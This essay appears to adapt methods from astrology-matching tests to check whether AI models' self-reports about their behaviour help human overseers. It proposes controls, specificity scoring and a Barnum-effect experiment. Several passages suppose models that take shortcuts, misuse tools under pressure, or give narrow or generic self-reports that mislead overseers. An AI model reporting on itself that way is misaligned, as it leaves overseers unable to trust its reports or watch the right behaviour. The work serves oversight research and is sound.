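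Ertel (2009), in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*, criticised the main result. Carlson had picked the two wrong profiles at random, so they sometimes resembled the right one, and an astrologer invited to take part complained about this. Carlson had also planned to check how often the right profile was the first or second choice, but he analysed each choice separately. Ertel combined the first and second choices and found 86 successes out of 116, compared with 77 expected by chance (p = 0.054). The astrologers' ratings of fit, combined in a similar way, gave p = 0.04.

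These are borderline, one-sided results from two analyses of the same astrologers' judgements, and Ertel agrees that they don't establish astrology. They also don't support the prediction of 50 per cent. But the criticism of the design is fair. If six models have nearly identical behaviour records, even perfect self-reports will fail a matching test. The team has to choose records that differ and decide in advance exactly how it will count successes.

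In a later test, reported in *The Astrotest*, Nanninga (1996) asked 44 astrologers to match seven charts with seven questionnaires. The astrologers had largely suggested the questions themselves. As a check, a few sceptics first tried to find the pairs from hidden clues. One got three right, but Nanninga saw no sign that clues gave the answers away. Half of the astrologers who stated an expectation thought they had matched all seven. The astrologers averaged 0.75 correct matches, and the best result was three.

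In *Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?* (Greenberg and Ferretti, 2024), 152 astrologers answered 12 questions with five options each. They averaged 2.49 correct answers, and guessing would average 2.4. Even the most experienced astrologers agreed with one another only 28 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Agreement between judges is also worth measuring in a test of self-reports. Judges who disagree have probably found little they could use, but if they agree on the wrong pairings, a clue in the reports has probably misled them.

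### A combined protocol

A matching test shows whether reports distinguish one model from another, but not whether they improve an overseer's decisions. Other designs show whether reports improve decisions, but not whether they distinguish models. Blandfort and Pawar report that most of their positive correlations failed at least one control, which is a good reason to use several tests together. An oversight team could combine them as follows.

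1. Choose at least six models and about a dozen situations in which they behave differently. Run each situation often enough to get a reliable rate, then lock the records away.
2. Ask every model for a self-report in a fresh conversation, with the same questions and word limit. Remove names and rewrite the reports in one style.
3. Write an uninformative text of the same length and tone. Also have someone write a good report on each model directly from its record, as a positive control.
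4. Give every judge the other models' average rate in each situation. Then randomly assign the judges to see nothing more, the uninformative text, another model's self-report, the model's own self-report, or the report written from the record.
5. Have the judges write down a predicted rate for each situation and how confident they are. Store the predictions before anyone opens the records.
6. Give the self-reports to new judges for the matching test, and the reports written from the records to another group for comparison.
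7. Have one group of raters score each claim for specificity and another score it for correctness.

The situations should include some where the model under test behaves better than average and some where it behaves worse, for the same reason that tests of explanations need both right and wrong answers. If the reports are about internal states, the team also needs sham trials. If the reports come from a model's activations, the team needs a judge who sees only the text.

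Suppose the judges' average errors are 18 points with no report, 17 with the uninformative text, 15 with another model's report, 14 with the model's own and 6 with the report written from the record. The model's own report would then have improved predictions by 4 points. One point came from having any text at all, two came from content that another model could have supplied, and one was specific to the model. The 6-point error in the last group shows that the judges could have done much better with a good report.

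Each control prevents a particular false conclusion.

| Control | False conclusion it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average rates of other models | The report is about this model, when it fits models in general | The team has to test several models in the same situations |
| Uninformative text | The content helped, when any text would have | Another group of judges, and a text that is truly empty |
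| Another model's report | The model knows itself, when it knows the subject | Another group, and many predictions, because the difference may be small |
| Matching test | The reports are distinctive, when they are only convincing | Several models with different records, and a search for hidden clues |
| Predictions made in advance | The report foretold the result, when it would have fitted any result | The team has to keep the records secret, and judges can't revise their reading |
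| Separate scores for specificity and correctness | A safe report is informative, or a detailed one is true | Two groups of raters, who work claim by claim |
| Report written from the record | Self-reports are empty, when the judges or records were at fault | A writer who has seen the records and so can't act as a judge |

Advance predictions matter most when a report is vague. "I may take shortcuts when goals are unclear" would seem to fit a misconduct rate of either 10 or 60 per cent. A judge who has to write down a number before seeing the record can't fit the report to the result afterwards. The people who believe in the reports should also approve the materials before the test. After Nanninga's test, most of the astrologers who replied said that the volunteers hadn't supplied enough information, although nearly all had asked for less than they received.

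Measuring the other models probably takes the most resources. A team that can't do it could ask several models about AI agents in general and use their average answer as a rough baseline. The baseline guards against a false success and the report written from the record guards against a false failure, so a team that has to leave something out should probably keep both.

### Scoring specificity and correctness

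Some rubrics for explanations already score specificity. The rubric in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) penalises vague, broad or generic statements, but raters judge each case on its own and don't need to know the alternatives. They can catch vague claims this way, but they can't reliably catch claims that are precise yet generic, such as Llama's prediction of 0 per cent for every exam subject.

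To catch those, raters can compare each claim with all six behaviour records, without knowing which model made it, and count how many it fits. If a claim fits k of the six, its specificity in bits is

specificity = log₂(6 / k)

A claim scores 0 bits if it fits all six records, 1 bit if it fits three, and about 2.6 bits if it fits only one. "I sometimes make mistakes under pressure" will probably score 0. "I give way to pushback more often on history than on mathematics" might fit two records and score about 1.6. If raters can't decide whether a claim fits a record, they should mark it as untestable instead of giving it the benefit of the doubt.

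The second group of raters then checks whether the claim fits the record of the model that made it. A specific claim that fits only another model's record is an error, however many bits it scores. The team should report the two results separately, because a report of safe generalities could get the same combined score as one with several useful claims and a few mistakes.

Claims can also be wrong by being too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) examines descriptions of what makes single units in a neural network respond, and tests whether scoring methods can detect descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. "Animals" is too broad for a unit that responds only to dogs, and "black cat" is too narrow for one that responds to all cats. Similarly, if a model misused tools under any kind of pressure but reported that it did so only near deadlines, an overseer who read the report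 would watch only the urgent jobs.

Carlson's experience is a reason to use different raters for the two scores. He asked volunteers to judge each section of a description separately, but they ranked nearly every section of their favourite description first. He discarded those data because he couldn't tell whether the volunteers had judged the sections independently. A rater who has just confirmed that a claim is correct may likewise see it as more specific than it is.

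### What language models can do as judges

Some of these comparisons need far more predictions than people can reasonably make. If a judge's predictions are right 80 per cent of the time with another model's report and 81 per cent with the model's own, a team would need about 25,000 independent predictions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Language models can make that many, and they can also search the materials for hidden clues, repeat the matching test with the reports in a different order, and do a first round of specificity scoring.

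A language model asked to predict another model's behaviour from its report may ignore the report. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language-model judges to predict how small classifiers would sort texts, for example by the occupation of the person described. The classifier had sorted half of the test texts wrongly, so a judge that ignored it and always chose the right category would score 50 per cent. On several datasets, judges scored above 70 per cent when given only the names of the categories, without examples or explanations. They evidently made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed their predictions only a little.

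Explanation quality sometimes made no difference to the judges' scores. In one set of occupations, one method explained the category "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Judges scored 71.2 per cent with either method. Explicitly telling the judges to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

Hiding the category names does not guarantee that judges will learn from the explanations. When Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", the best explanation just revealed the hidden name, for instance that Class_0 meant "surgeon", and contained no information about how the classifier worked. A matching test has the same weakness if a self-report mentions the model's developer or size. The team can measure the problem by adding a text that reveals only the model's identity.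 If this text does as well as the self-reports, judges may be relying on what they already know about the model.

These judges had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Stronger judges may attend more closely to explanations, but they also have more knowledge of how AI models behave. Poché and colleagues recommend using several judges and including more of the cases that the classifier got wrong. A team testing self-reports could likewise include more situations where the model departs from the average, but it couldn't then treat the results as estimates of accuracy in everyday use.

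A team should also check that its judge responds to content. *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (2026) compares analysts' explanations with paraphrases of them, and a good judge should usually call these pairs ties. A judge that called everything a tie would pass this check, so the team also needs pairs of texts that differ in one important fact.

Language models can't show how a report affects people, and in Hong and Roth's experiment the models' predictions often differed from people's. The human participants wrote why they made each guess, which helped the researchers see when an explanation had misled a participant. A language model can also write reasons for its guesses, but these are post-hoc explanations and may not be faithful. The final comparison between the model's own report and the uninformative text therefore needs human judges, preferably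 people who oversee agents in their work.

### A Forer experiment for overseers

No published experiment seems to have shown overseers identical generic self-reports under different models' names and asked how well each one fits. The closest is probably *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), in which people judged fictitious predictions that an AI had supposedly made about them. They found positive predictions more valid, personal, reliable and useful. But like Forer's students, they were judging descriptions of themselves rather than of a model.

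An experiment on overseers could begin with four models whose behaviour records clearly differ. The researchers would draft general statements, such as "I try to follow instructions, but I can misread a goal that is unclear", and ask each model whether each one describes it. They would keep thirteen statements that all four models accept, so that they could truthfully present the same text as any model's description of itself.

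The participants should be people who regularly supervise AI agents. Each would first read a one-page record of one model's behaviour, so that they know something about their subject, as Forer's students did. The researchers would then assign them at random to one of four groups:

- The first reads the generic self-report under the model's name.
- The second reads a specific self-report, which the model wrote after seeing its own full record.
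- The third reads another model's specific self-report under this model's name. The researchers would have to explain this deception afterwards.
- The fourth reads no report.

Participants who read a report would rate from 0 to 5 how well it fits the model, then mark each statement as true, false or uncertain. They would also rate how much better the report fits this model than other models, because Greene's students recognised a generic sketch when he asked them a similar question. Everyone would then predict the model's behaviour in three situations that the one-page record leaves out, and say how confident they are. Finally, those with a report would see all four models' records and choose the one their report describes. Readers of the generic report should choose correctly about a quarter of the time.

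If overseers are prone to a Barnum effect, they will rate the generic report highly for fit whichever model's name is on it, perhaps as highly as the true specific report. If they also call it distinctive, they have mistaken a general description for a particular one. If they rate it high for fit but low for distinctiveness, they have understood it correctly, and developers should stop asking only whether a self-report seems accurate. The generic report does harm if people who read it make more confident predictions than people who read no report, but no more accurate ones.

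With about 70 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 point in the ratings, the experiment would have at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point difference between the generic and specific reports. If the two really get the same ratings, it would have about the same chance of ruling out a difference that large. The third group is important for interpreting a null result. If overseers rate another model's specific report as highly as the right one, they are not comparing the reports with the record, and researchers could learn little about vagueness from their ratings of the generic report.
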